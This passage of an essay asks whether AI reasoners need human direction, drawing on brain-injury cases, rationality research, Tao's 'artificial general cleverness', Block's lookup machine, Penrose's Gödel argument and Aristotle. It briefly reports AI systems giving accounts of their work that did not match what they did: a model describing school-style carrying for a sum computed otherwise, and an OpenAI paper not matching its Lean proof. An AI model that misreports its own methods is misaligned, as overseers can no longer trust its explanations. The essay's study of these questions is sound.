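A rare condition called auto-activation deficit is the closest human parallel to a reasoner that works only when directed. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain. The patients had normal intellectual abilities and could move, and they acted when prompted, but they did almost nothing on their own initiative. Patients like these may stay in the same place all day without speaking, and outside stimulation helps only partly and temporarily, according to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*.

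Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one such patient for three years. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, had spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke, he did not speak or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. When asked directly, he said his mind felt completely empty.

Fifteen months after the overdose, LD scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern and the average score is 100. Three years after the overdose he scored 92, so his reasoning on this test had not improved. But his initiative had returned. He was choosing films to watch, shopping regularly and dreaming again, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent.

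LD is an imperfect example of good reasoning without initiative, because his memory was poor, he did badly on tests of planning and mental flexibility, and after three years he still depended on others to organise complicated activities. Riveros and colleagues mention a patient who lost initiative but had no such trouble with planning, and another with the opposite pattern. These two cases are better evidence that either initiative or planning can be impaired without the other, although two patients are very few.

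Auto-activation deficit is also different from having no goals. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, many people with adynamia, a related and usually less severe problem, can describe their plans well but can't get started. Someone who reminds them to begin isn't choosing their goals. Laplane's patients may have lost more, since some said their minds were empty. But an observer who sees only a motionless person can't easily tell whether that person has no goal or has one that doesn't lead to action.

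### How much fluid intelligence explains

All these cases are examples of good reasoning only if an IQ score measures reasoning. The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that it often doesn't in patients with frontal lobe damage. IQ tests measure both fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and other knowledge learned long ago. An accountant with a brain injury may keep his vocabulary and general knowledge, and so a high IQ, while losing some of his ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If so, his failures in life might be failures of reasoning.

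Duncan and his co-authors tested this idea on 44 patients with frontal damage in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010). The patients' estimated IQ before their injuries was about 110, the same as that of a group of healthy volunteers. After the injuries, the patients averaged 91 on a test of fluid intelligence, while the volunteers averaged 104.

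The study then compared patients with volunteers of equal fluid intelligence. If patients sort cards as well as these volunteers, lower fluid intelligence is enough to explain why patients in general sort cards badly. If they still do worse, something else must be wrong too. The table gives the average scores before adjusting for fluid intelligence, and "Yes" in the last column means that no statistically significant difference remained after the adjustment.

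| Test | What the person does | Patients | Volunteers | Explained by fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Finds a sorting rule by trial and error, then finds a new one | 12.9 errors | 8.0 errors | Yes |
| Verbal fluency | Lists words beginning with a given letter | 34 words | 42 words | Yes |
| Iowa Gambling | Learns which packs of cards pay best over time | −1.2 | 13.8 | Yes |
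| Go–No go | Taps after one tap, but does nothing after two | 2.5 out of 3 | 2.9 out of 3 | No |
| Hayling | Ends a sentence with a word that doesn't fit | 3.9 out of 6 | 5.0 out of 6 | No |
| Proverbs | Explains what proverbs mean | 1.8 out of 3 | 2.7 out of 3 | No |
| Faux Pas | Spots tactless remarks in stories | 17.5 out of 20 | 19.1 out of 20 | No |
| Hotel | Divides 15 minutes between five jobs | 585 seconds off | 319 seconds off | No |

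The Iowa score is the number of cautious choices minus the number of risky ones. The Hotel score adds up how many seconds each job's time was from the ideal three minutes, so an even split scores 0 and spending the whole time on one job scores 1,440.

These results weaken the case for a clean separation between reasoning and self-control. Some problems that look like poor self-control, such as sticking to an old sorting rule, may simply be poor reasoning. But the patients did worse than equally good reasoners on the Hotel task, the closest of the eight to running one's own day.

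The exact dividing line is uncertain. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that frontal patients remained worse at verbal fluency after a similar adjustment. The "yes" for the Iowa task may not apply to people like EVR, because only three of the patients in that half of the study had damage mainly in the lower middle (ventromedial) region. The meningioma patients with ventromedial damage did badly on the Iowa task although their intellect was no worse than the comparison group's.

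The result for the Hotel task is firmer. Smith and colleagues gave a shorter version to 32 patients with injuries in various parts of the brain, and again found that lower fluid intelligence didn't account for their difficulty with it. They got the same result for a test of judgement about everyday situations. But patients who did badly on one test did not reliably do badly on the other, and no single region of the brain seemed responsible for both. Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks have so many interacting parts that almost any brain injury can disrupt them. If that is right, self-direction isn't a single ability, and a person or a machine might be good at choosing between jobs but bad at remembering to switch.

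### Jack, Anne and George

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for a similar separation in healthy people. He distinguishes the algorithmic mind, which determines how well someone can carry out demanding mental steps, from the reflective mind, which includes the person's goals, beliefs and habits of thinking, such as looking for evidence against their own opinion. IQ tests mostly measure the algorithmic mind, because the examiner sets the problem and tells everyone to try hard. In everyday life, people have to decide whether a question deserves more thought. In *Rational and Irrational Thought* (Scientific American, 2009), Stanovich calls the inability to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia".

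One of his examples is a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

More than 80 per cent of people say that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But there are only two possibilities:

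- If Anne is married, then she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried.
- If Anne is unmarried, then Jack is a married person looking at her.

The answer is "yes" either way. Most people can work this out if the third option is missing, because they then know they have to consider both cases. People with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to do so without that hint. They have the ability to solve the puzzle, but don't realise they need to use it. The missing option works rather like the sound in the Hotel task.

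Other errors depend on whose side a person is on. Stanovich and Richard West told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent wanted to ban its sale in the United States. When another group read that the dangerous car was a Ford and the ban would be in Germany, only about 51 per cent supported it. Stanovich calls this myside bias. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports that this bias is almost unrelated to intelligence among university students.

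Performance on many other puzzles, including Wason's cards, does rise with intelligence, but the correlations are only about 0.20 to 0.35. These figures come largely from students, whose intelligence varies less than the general public's, which makes the correlations smaller. Stanovich and West say that a good deal of separation between intelligence and performance remains after correcting for this.

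### The rationality test

When the article appeared in 2014, Stanovich and West were developing a full test of rational thinking, which they published with Maggie Toplak in 2016. The total score on its 20 parts correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, much higher than the figures for individual puzzles had suggested.

The two findings are compatible. A single short puzzle is an unreliable measure, because people make lucky guesses and careless mistakes. Much of this noise cancels out when researchers add up many puzzles. If each of *n* puzzles has a correlation of *a* with intelligence, and any two of the puzzles have a correlation of *b* with each other, the total score has a correlation with intelligence of

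n × a / √(n + n(n − 1) × b).

With 20 puzzles, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.15, this comes to 6 / √77, or about 0.68. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how 20 weak relationships can add up to a strong one.

The strength of the correlation between intelligence and rationality affects how many intelligent people are less rational than average. If both traits follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.3, about 26 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would be less rational than average. At 0.7, only about 2.5 per cent would be. Intelligent people who are bad at thinking rationally certainly exist, but Stanovich's own test suggests that they are much rarer than his early writing implied. Myside bias remains an exception, because if the individual tasks are unrelated to intelligence, the total score would be too.

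The test also measures only part of self-direction. Stanovich and West define rational action as doing what suits one's goals and beliefs, so a person could score well while pursuing a goal that isn't worth having. Good decisions in a laboratory don't guarantee a well-run life either. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports that ventromedial damage, the kind EVR had, was associated with less biased choices in an experiment, but one patient in the study, a man with damage on both sides, had developed personality disturbances.

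### From people to networks

The human cases support the weaker form of the original argument, that a system *can* reason well and still need direction to start or steer its own work. Laplane's patients kept a normal intellect while losing nearly all initiative, though they were not exceptional reasoners.

These cases give much less support to the claim that AI systems will always be like this. Which abilities a brain injury separates depends on anatomy. LD probably recovered his drive because the injury mostly spared a lower part of the basal ganglia involved in motivation, though it badly damaged the parts above, which matter more for planning. Nobody knows whether a trained network divides its work in a comparable way. Training could even make the abilities develop together, since a developer who rewards a model for completing a week-long project rewards both reasoning and steering.

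The correlation of 0.7 doesn't apply to machines either, because it describes differences between people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain and find hard thinking tiring. Many people miss the answer about Anne because they stop thinking too early. A developer can set a model to reason for longer, and training on checkable answers already makes models more likely to recheck their work. A model may therefore be better than people at some of the habits Stanovich attributes to the reflective mind, and still fail to identify a side result that matters more than its assigned task.

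A chatbot waiting for its next message looks a little like a patient waiting for a prompt, but it is inert only because of its harness, which a programmer can change. The patient is inert because of an injury, and none of the drugs that doctors tried on LD restored his initiative. Keeping the model running doesn't give it a final goal, but the occasional sound in the Hotel task didn't give the patients one either, and it still helped them do the work.

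EVR is a better example than Laplane's patients of someone without the capacity in premise 3, because his judgement about what to do was terrible. But he raises a different problem for the argument, because he didn't wait for instructions. He went into business and lost his money. A system that judges its aims badly might likewise be able to act without direction, and need it only in the sense that somebody *ought* to direct it.

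## Cleverness and intelligence

EVR shows that a person can be intelligent and still run his life badly. Critics of AI often make a different distinction, accepting that AI systems solve hard problems but saying that this makes the systems clever, not intelligent.

People who call AI clever but not intelligent can mean different things. The mathematician Terence Tao objects that the systems rely on improvised and unreliable methods. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that gives excellent answers without doing anything that deserves to be called thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that intelligence requires conscious understanding, which he thinks no computer can have. A system could have one of these faults without the others. Aristotle used "cleverness" in another sense, to mean skill at reaching any end, good or bad.

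### Tao's artificial general cleverness

In December 2025 Tao wrote on Mastodon that he doubted current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence. He thought they were reaching something weaker but still valuable, which he called "artificial general cleverness". He defined general cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc methods. These methods may rely on chance or brute force, lack any sound basis, or fail. They may also be impossible to interpret, or be variations on tricks in the training data. He thought such methods work particularly well alongside strict checks that reject bad attempts.

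For decades nobody knew whether 42 is the sum of three cubes of whole numbers, positive or negative. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three such numbers, each 17 digits long, after a search that took over a million hours of computing time. A computer can check the answer instantly. Designing the search took ingenuity, but the search itself was mostly trial and error, and finding the numbers didn't explain why they work. Tao describes a similar disappointment with AI, which he compares to learning how a magician did a trick.

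His definition combines several faults that don't always occur together. Brute force can be perfectly reliable. Chess programs, for example, never make a mistake in endgames they can look up in a complete table. How interpretable a method is depends partly on who is trying to interpret it. And nearly all human mathematics includes variations on tricks learned from other people. Unreliability matters most for the argument about human direction, because someone or something has to check a system that often fails.

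Tao described this fault more exactly in an interview from when reasoning models were still new. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he said that flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface. The errors are subtle but, once spotted, "really stupid", and no human would have made them. He said AI lacked a mathematical sense of smell, the intuition that something is off, and struggled to notice when it had taken a wrong turn. Tao contrasted this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which can evaluate a chess position as good for White but can't explain why. An AI with the same feel for proof strategies could split a problem into two parts and judge whether both looked easier than the original and were still likely to be true.

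The systems that found long proofs in 2026 must have had some such sense of which steps were promising. Recognizing bad proofs is a separate ability. The wrong sign in OpenAI's October manuscripts is roughly the kind of error Tao had in mind, but human mathematicians often get signs wrong too, so this error at least isn't peculiar to machines.

Tao's opinion of the systems has risen as their results have improved. In September 2024 he compared one model to a mediocre graduate student, according to Nicholson (2026) in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, an article on OpenAI's own site. By March 2026 he was calling current models "ready for primetime". In September 2026 he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. He published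 it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

Tao (2026) still sees large gaps. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture, he calls AI performance "extremely jagged". He describes it as astounding at mathematics, where computers can check the answers and there is plenty of good written material to learn from, but inadequate at tasks that call for subjective judgement, depend on the physical world, or offer little data. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Navier–Stokes proof. He told Mint, in *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, that a model capable of this would probably be capable of many other things. Both could be right, because a system can be good at many other things and still bad at some that people find easy.

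Most of Tao's recent criticism concerns AI's effect on people's understanding. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him on the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis: "It's like strip-mining the landscape." Mathematicians get the fruits, he said, and the land is barren afterwards. The Indian Express reports that in his October lecture he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not places to live. Willison (2026) quotes his fear that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it.

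These complaints are serious, but they would be just as serious if the model fully understood its own proofs. A student who copies from an answer book learns very little, however intelligent the book's author was. The complaints therefore add little to the case that the systems are merely clever.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that useful answers can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Cohn is writing about people, but if the same holds for machines, a system with answers and no understanding should be bad at choosing its next question. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, an essay by a mathematician of 45 years' standing, makes a similar claim about compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. Inventing it involved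 asking the right questions, which the mathematician believes current AI would not have known how to do. Nobody has tested this guess, and the unconfirmed suspicion that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the problems in its 722 manuscripts would, if true, count against it.

Tao's worry about practical uses of AI also fits his original idea of cleverness. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, a Chinese report of another talk he gave in October, says he is concerned about electricity grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design. An AI system might find a plan that works perfectly in a mathematical model of the grid because the model leaves something out. Such a plan would cause a blackout even though Lean would verify the calculation.

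### Block's conversation machine

The table of questions and answers that Tim Maudlin mentioned comes from a 1981 paper by Ned Block, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. His machine works like this:

1. A judge will exchange typed messages with the machine for an hour. There is a limit to how fast anyone can type, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
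2. Programmers write out every conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. To keep the answers consistent, they might imagine how a particular aunt would reply.
3. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line.
4. When the judge types again, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far, prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

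The machine would answer anything the judge could think of, but only by finding a matching entry and reading out a line. Block thought that it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on whether they are sensible.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge sends only ten messages and has a billion sensible choices each time, which is not many for a ten-word sentence. The table then needs 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his machine only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is the capacity to answer sensibly, then a machine with that capacity would be intelligent even if nobody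 could build it.

This works as a reply to the definition. But most people who judge AI by its answers treat those answers as evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends a great deal on the size of the table. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, fewer than 10¹². A model that small can't store a reply to everything people might type, so it must produce most of its replies by a process that needs far less storage. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that, in a universe like ours, passing a long enough conversation test is therefore strong evidence of intelligence.

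The process might be efficient and still unintelligent. Block's example shows that looking up a reply is not thinking, but it doesn't show which other processes are. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out how it produces its replies.

### Inside a language model

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) claims that a trained network has no internal representation of the complex relationships between the examples it learned from. He writes that engineers have made machines "do clever things" but have made almost no progress on understanding. At the time, there was little direct evidence about what large language models represent.

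In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Texas or rabbits, and traced how one pattern leads to another. Then they changed a pattern to see whether the output changed as predicted.

When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered Austin. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. But the researchers found a pattern for Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step.

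They also gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So a program that predicts one fragment at a time can still work toward a final word from the start of a line.

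The model added 36 and 59 in an odder way. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

This evidence makes Block's table a poor description of language models. It is less damaging to Tao's view, because combining a rough estimate with a last digit is the kind of improvised method he describes, although it works for sums the model has never seen. The evidence is limited because Lindsey and his colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model they studied was far weaker than the ones that proved theorems in 2026.

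The Navier–Stokes work may be a similar case to the false account of the addition. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In both cases a correct answer came with an explanation of a different method, though nobody has shown that the two mismatches have the same cause.

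Such mismatches don't distinguish machines from people very well. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair more often than any other. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality, and hardly anyone accepted that position could have mattered.

### Penrose's Gödel argument

Penrose thinks intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires consciousness, so he has suggested calling AI "artificial cleverness". No computation that researchers find inside a language model would convince him that it is intelligent. In an interview with the journalist Kam Patel, *The ascendancy of man* (1995), he accepts that computers can do many things that people can't, but says something else is needed to understand what the computations mean and what they are for. He doesn't think this has to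 be human or even biological. In his view, no computer could be truly intelligent, but a device that exploited some still undiscovered physics might be.

If that is true, computers will always need someone to make sense of their results, which is the strongest reading of premise 4. Penrose bases his claim mainly on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. For any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G(F) about whole numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it. Suppose F is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false, which contradicts F's soundness. So F can't prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

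Anyone who follows that argument seems to know something that F can't prove. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are not computers. His reasoning in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures every method by which mathematicians can establish truths of arithmetic.
2. Mathematicians can see that F is sound.
3. They can also see that if F is sound, G(F) is true.
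4. So they can establish G(F).
5. F can't prove G(F), so it doesn't capture all their methods after all.
6. The same goes for any other formal system, and therefore for any computer program.

Premise 3 is fine, and F itself can prove something very similar, but premise 2 is a problem. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain. It could run to billions of lines, and nobody could tell whether everything it proved was true. A person can't find out by introspection which system she is either. She might learn it from brain scans, but then she would be using information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving G(F) from F plus extra information.

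Penrose answers that F must break down into axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would not rely on a rule they found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers thinks this is one of the least convincing parts of the book. A neural network isn't divided into axioms and rules. Logicians can construct a formal system that proves the same statements, but one of its "rules" might be as complicated as the whole network. A mathematician could use such a rule soundly all her life without being able to see that it is valid.

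Penrose's argument still supports the claim that mathematicians are not using a procedure they *know* to be sound. Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose needs a reason to reject the second possibility.

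### Feferman's objections

The logician Solomon Feferman criticizes Penrose's argument even though he shares its conclusion. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, he calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible but says that the Gödel argument does nothing to strengthen that opinion.

He lists a number of technical mistakes. For example, Penrose says that if F is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, then F remains consistent when you add G(F) as an axiom. One counterexample is ordinary arithmetic with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" added. This system is consistent, because arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the new axiom. The system's G(F) is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, which implies that arithmetic is consistent. That contradicts the false axiom, so adding G(F) makes the system inconsistent,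 even though G(F) is true.

Feferman doesn't think these mistakes alone refute the argument. His deeper objection is to Penrose's account of how people come to trust a system. Penrose says people grasp the abstract objects the axioms describe and see that the axioms are true of those objects. Feferman replies that people can come to trust a system without special access to abstract objects. Logicians can often show that a doubtful system is consistent if a simpler one is, and then they need to trust only the simpler one.

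Feferman does agree with Penrose about how mathematicians work. He writes that it would be ridiculous to imagine them generating every possible proof until one reaches the theorem they want. They combine rough methods, insight and inspiration, without general rules, and a mechanical check can confirm the result only afterwards. Feferman thought machines could not work this way. But the systems that proved theorems in 2026 didn't generate every possible proof either, so his description no longer distinguishes people from machines as clearly as it did when he wrote it.

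### Nobody can vouch for their own consistency

Penrose has another argument, which Chalmers takes more seriously because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a formal system F and see that it is sound. Suppose I know that I am F. I also know that I am sound, so F must be sound. So is F′, which is F together with the knowledge that I am F. It follows that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and I have just worked this out. But F′ can't prove G(F′), and I am now F′. Penrose says I must give up the idea that I am a formal system to escape this contradiction.

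Strictly, this shows only that I could never *know* that I am F. That would still be awkward for believers in AI, because neuroscientists could then never discover which program a brain runs.

Chalmers puts the blame on a different assumption, "I know that I am sound", and credits Daryl McCullough with the central idea. He shows that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even for a thinker that is not a computer. The thinker needs only to know basic arithmetic, to draw simple conclusions from its beliefs, and to know what it believes. Take a statement G that amounts to "I do not believe G". Gödel's methods allow anyone who can do arithmetic to construct one. The thinker can then reason:

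1. Suppose I believe G. Then I believe what follows from it, namely that I don't believe G.
2. I also know what I believe, so I believe that I *do* believe G. That makes my beliefs contradictory.
3. But I am certain that my beliefs are not contradictory. So I don't believe G.
4. That is what G says, so G is true, and I now believe it.
5. By steps 1 and 2, my beliefs are contradictory.

None of these steps involves programs or formal systems. A brain that ran on undiscovered physics would have the same problem if it claimed to be certain of its own consistency. Dropping the certainty in step 3 solves the problem. A thinker's beliefs may well be consistent, but the thinker can't know this beyond all doubt.

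The history of mathematics also gives little reason to claim such certainty. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, when Frege's second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell sent him a letter showing that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Mathematicians trust their usual axioms because these seem sensible and nobody has found a contradiction in over a century of use. An AI system can accept the axioms on the same fallible grounds, along with the Gödel statement that follows. So Penrose's argument doesn't show that people can do anything here that computers can't. Computers may still lack consciousness, but Penrose would need a different argument to show this, and would then have to show that conscious understanding affects what a system can do.

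### A proof that nobody yet understood

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release is a good case on which to try out all three ideas. Imagine a map of towns joined by roads. You have to give each town a colour, and each road has a rule such as "if this end is red, the other end must be blue". Once you know the colour at one end, the rule allows just one colour at the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find one: guess a colour for one town and follow the roads. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, says that things become very hard as soon as a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, no efficient program can reliably tell a map on which you can satisfy 99 per cent of the rules from one on which you can't satisfy even 1 per cent. (This assumes that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, as nearly all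 experts believe.)

The conjecture matters because it would settle how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answer to many practical-looking problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, describes her reaction on the night of the release in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. It mentioned earlier work without explaining how that work could apply, and many citations seemed irrelevant. At its centre was an entirely new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, which was neither of the kinds she expected. She called it "alien craziness", and added that there was a lot to learn from the aliens. The result came with a Lean certificate, but as far as Aaronson could tell, no human had yet understood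 it.

On Tao's definition, the proof has features of both cleverness and intelligence. It was opaque, and its readers relied on a computer to confirm that it worked. But a strange new code is hard to dismiss as a trick copied from the training data. The opacity may also be temporary, and if Moshkovitz comes to understand the proof next year, it would be odd to say that it has changed from clever to intelligent. On Tao's view, the criterion should be how the model found the proof, but a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying the next thing.

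The result is clearer for Block's example, a machine that looks up its answers in a table, because nobody had a proof to put in the table. But this test is weak, since an extraordinarily lucky blind search would also pass it.

The proof changes nothing for Penrose. Lean's certificate shows that the conclusion follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules, and he never denied that a machine could produce such a proof. His argument concerns statements like G(F), which can't be proved in the system you start with. The Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be provable in such a system, but so are Fermat's Last Theorem and the other theorems that people proved first and that now have a version in Lean. If proving those took conscious understanding, then either the model has it too, or a machine can do the same work without it. Someone who takes the second option can reserve the word "intelligence"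 for conscious beings, but can't use it to predict which theorems machines will be unable to prove.

Bishop also denies that computers understand anything, but he describes what they lack as the ability to "seamlessly apply knowledge from one domain into another". A machine could demonstrate that ability. A proof that combined ideas from distant fields would be some evidence of it, whether or not the machine that found the proof was conscious.

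### Kepler's guesses

People use ad hoc methods too, and Tao's favourite example is Johannes Kepler. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview, Tao tells how Kepler tried to explain the sizes of the planets' orbits. The six known planets had five gaps between them, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube. Kepler decided that God had fitted one solid into each gap. He needed data to confirm this, and eventually took it from the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe without permission. The theory was off by about 10 per cent. After years of more attempts, Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses, and ten years later he found his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year.

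Kepler based his third law on six data points. Tao says he was lucky that it held, because a later astronomer, Johann Bode, fitted a formula to the planets' distances in much the same way. Bode's formula correctly gave the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but it was far off for Neptune, which showed that the earlier matches were a fluke.

Patel suggests that Kepler was like a language model set to give unusually random answers. If so, he fits the definition of general cleverness very well, because his guesses were often groundless and Brahe's data filtered out the bad ones. Yet nobody concludes that Kepler wasn't intelligent. If intelligence differs from cleverness, the difference must lie in something besides the guessing, perhaps in Kepler's willingness to give up a theory he found beautiful because it was wrong by 10 per cent. Tao also suspects that Kepler instinctively trusted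 the third law less than the others, which looks like the sense of smell that Tao found lacking in AI.

It can't be the whole difference, though, because people also rely on outside checks. Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about the tightest way to stack spheres, but after years of work the journal's referees still could not certify the whole proof. The Indian Express reports that he then turned to computer verification, which took about 20 years of human labour and some 500,000 lines of code. Hales was intelligent, not merely clever, even though he needed a proof checker. If a model needs one more often than he does, that difference is one of degree and may shrink.

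### Whether the line keeps moving

Defenders of AI often complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a human who had produced OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Calling a person brilliant and a machine merely clever for the same proof does look like a double standard.

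It is sometimes right to stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence after a machine succeeds at it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, which showed that a machine can excel at chess without general intelligence. In his post on cleverness, Tao suggests that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in humans but much more loosely connected in AI. A proof that would earn a person a medal may therefore be weaker evidence of intelligence when a machine produces it.

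But people can make this excuse every time, and Tao's comparison with a magic trick shows how easily it can mislead. If learning how something works makes it seem unintelligent, no machine we understand could count as intelligent. Experts have also been wrong about what a task requires. The New Indian Express reports that in October 2026 Tao did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and thought it would take a new kind of AI as well as new mathematics. Alpöge and Claude announced a proof the next month. Tao seems to accept that views like this have to change, since he told Patel that our assessment of which tasks require intelligence "has to be reordered quite a bit".

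Block and Penrose can't fairly be accused of changing their standard for intelligence as machines improved. Block's paper is from 1981, and Penrose has believed since he was a student in the 1950s that something lies beyond computation. But Penrose avoids the charge because no theorem a machine proves could count against his view.

Tao's complaint about the sense of smell is more useful because someone could test it. A researcher could take a few hundred recent proofs, put a subtle mistake into half of them, and ask models and mathematicians to identify the flawed ones within a limited time and without Lean. For a fair test, the mistakes should come from both human and AI drafts, since each group may be better at spotting the other's mistakes. If the models did as well as the mathematicians, this version of the claim that they are merely clever would be much weaker.

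## Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

Tao and Penrose use the word "cleverness" to criticise the way machines reach their answers. Aristotle contrasted cleverness with the wisdom to have the right aim. That wisdom resembles the capacity in premise 3 to set and judge one's own aims.

### Aristotle's clever villain

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to do what leads to a goal we have set ourselves, and to reach it. He considers cleverness praiseworthy when the goal is noble and "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A burglar who has studied the guards' routine and packed the right tools may deliberate correctly. Aristotle says that such a man reaches his goal but has "got for himself a great evil".

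Aristotle holds that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right aim. He treats practical reasoning as an argument whose first premise states what is best. A burglar who starts from the premise that money is best can't correct it by reasoning carefully through the later steps. Aristotle thinks the right first premise comes from moral virtue, which people acquire largely through upbringing and habit. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because a wicked person starts from the wrong premise.

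Good impulses aren't enough either. Children and animals can be naturally brave or fair, but Aristotle compares someone who has these qualities without reason to a strong body that falls hard because it can't see.

He therefore supports only part of premise 3. He agrees that judging aims belongs to an excellence of the mind, and that skill in finding the means to an end doesn't provide that excellence. But he would not expect anyone to acquire it by becoming cleverer. On his view, a developer who wanted a practically wise machine would have to give it something like a good character.

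### Hume and Korsgaard

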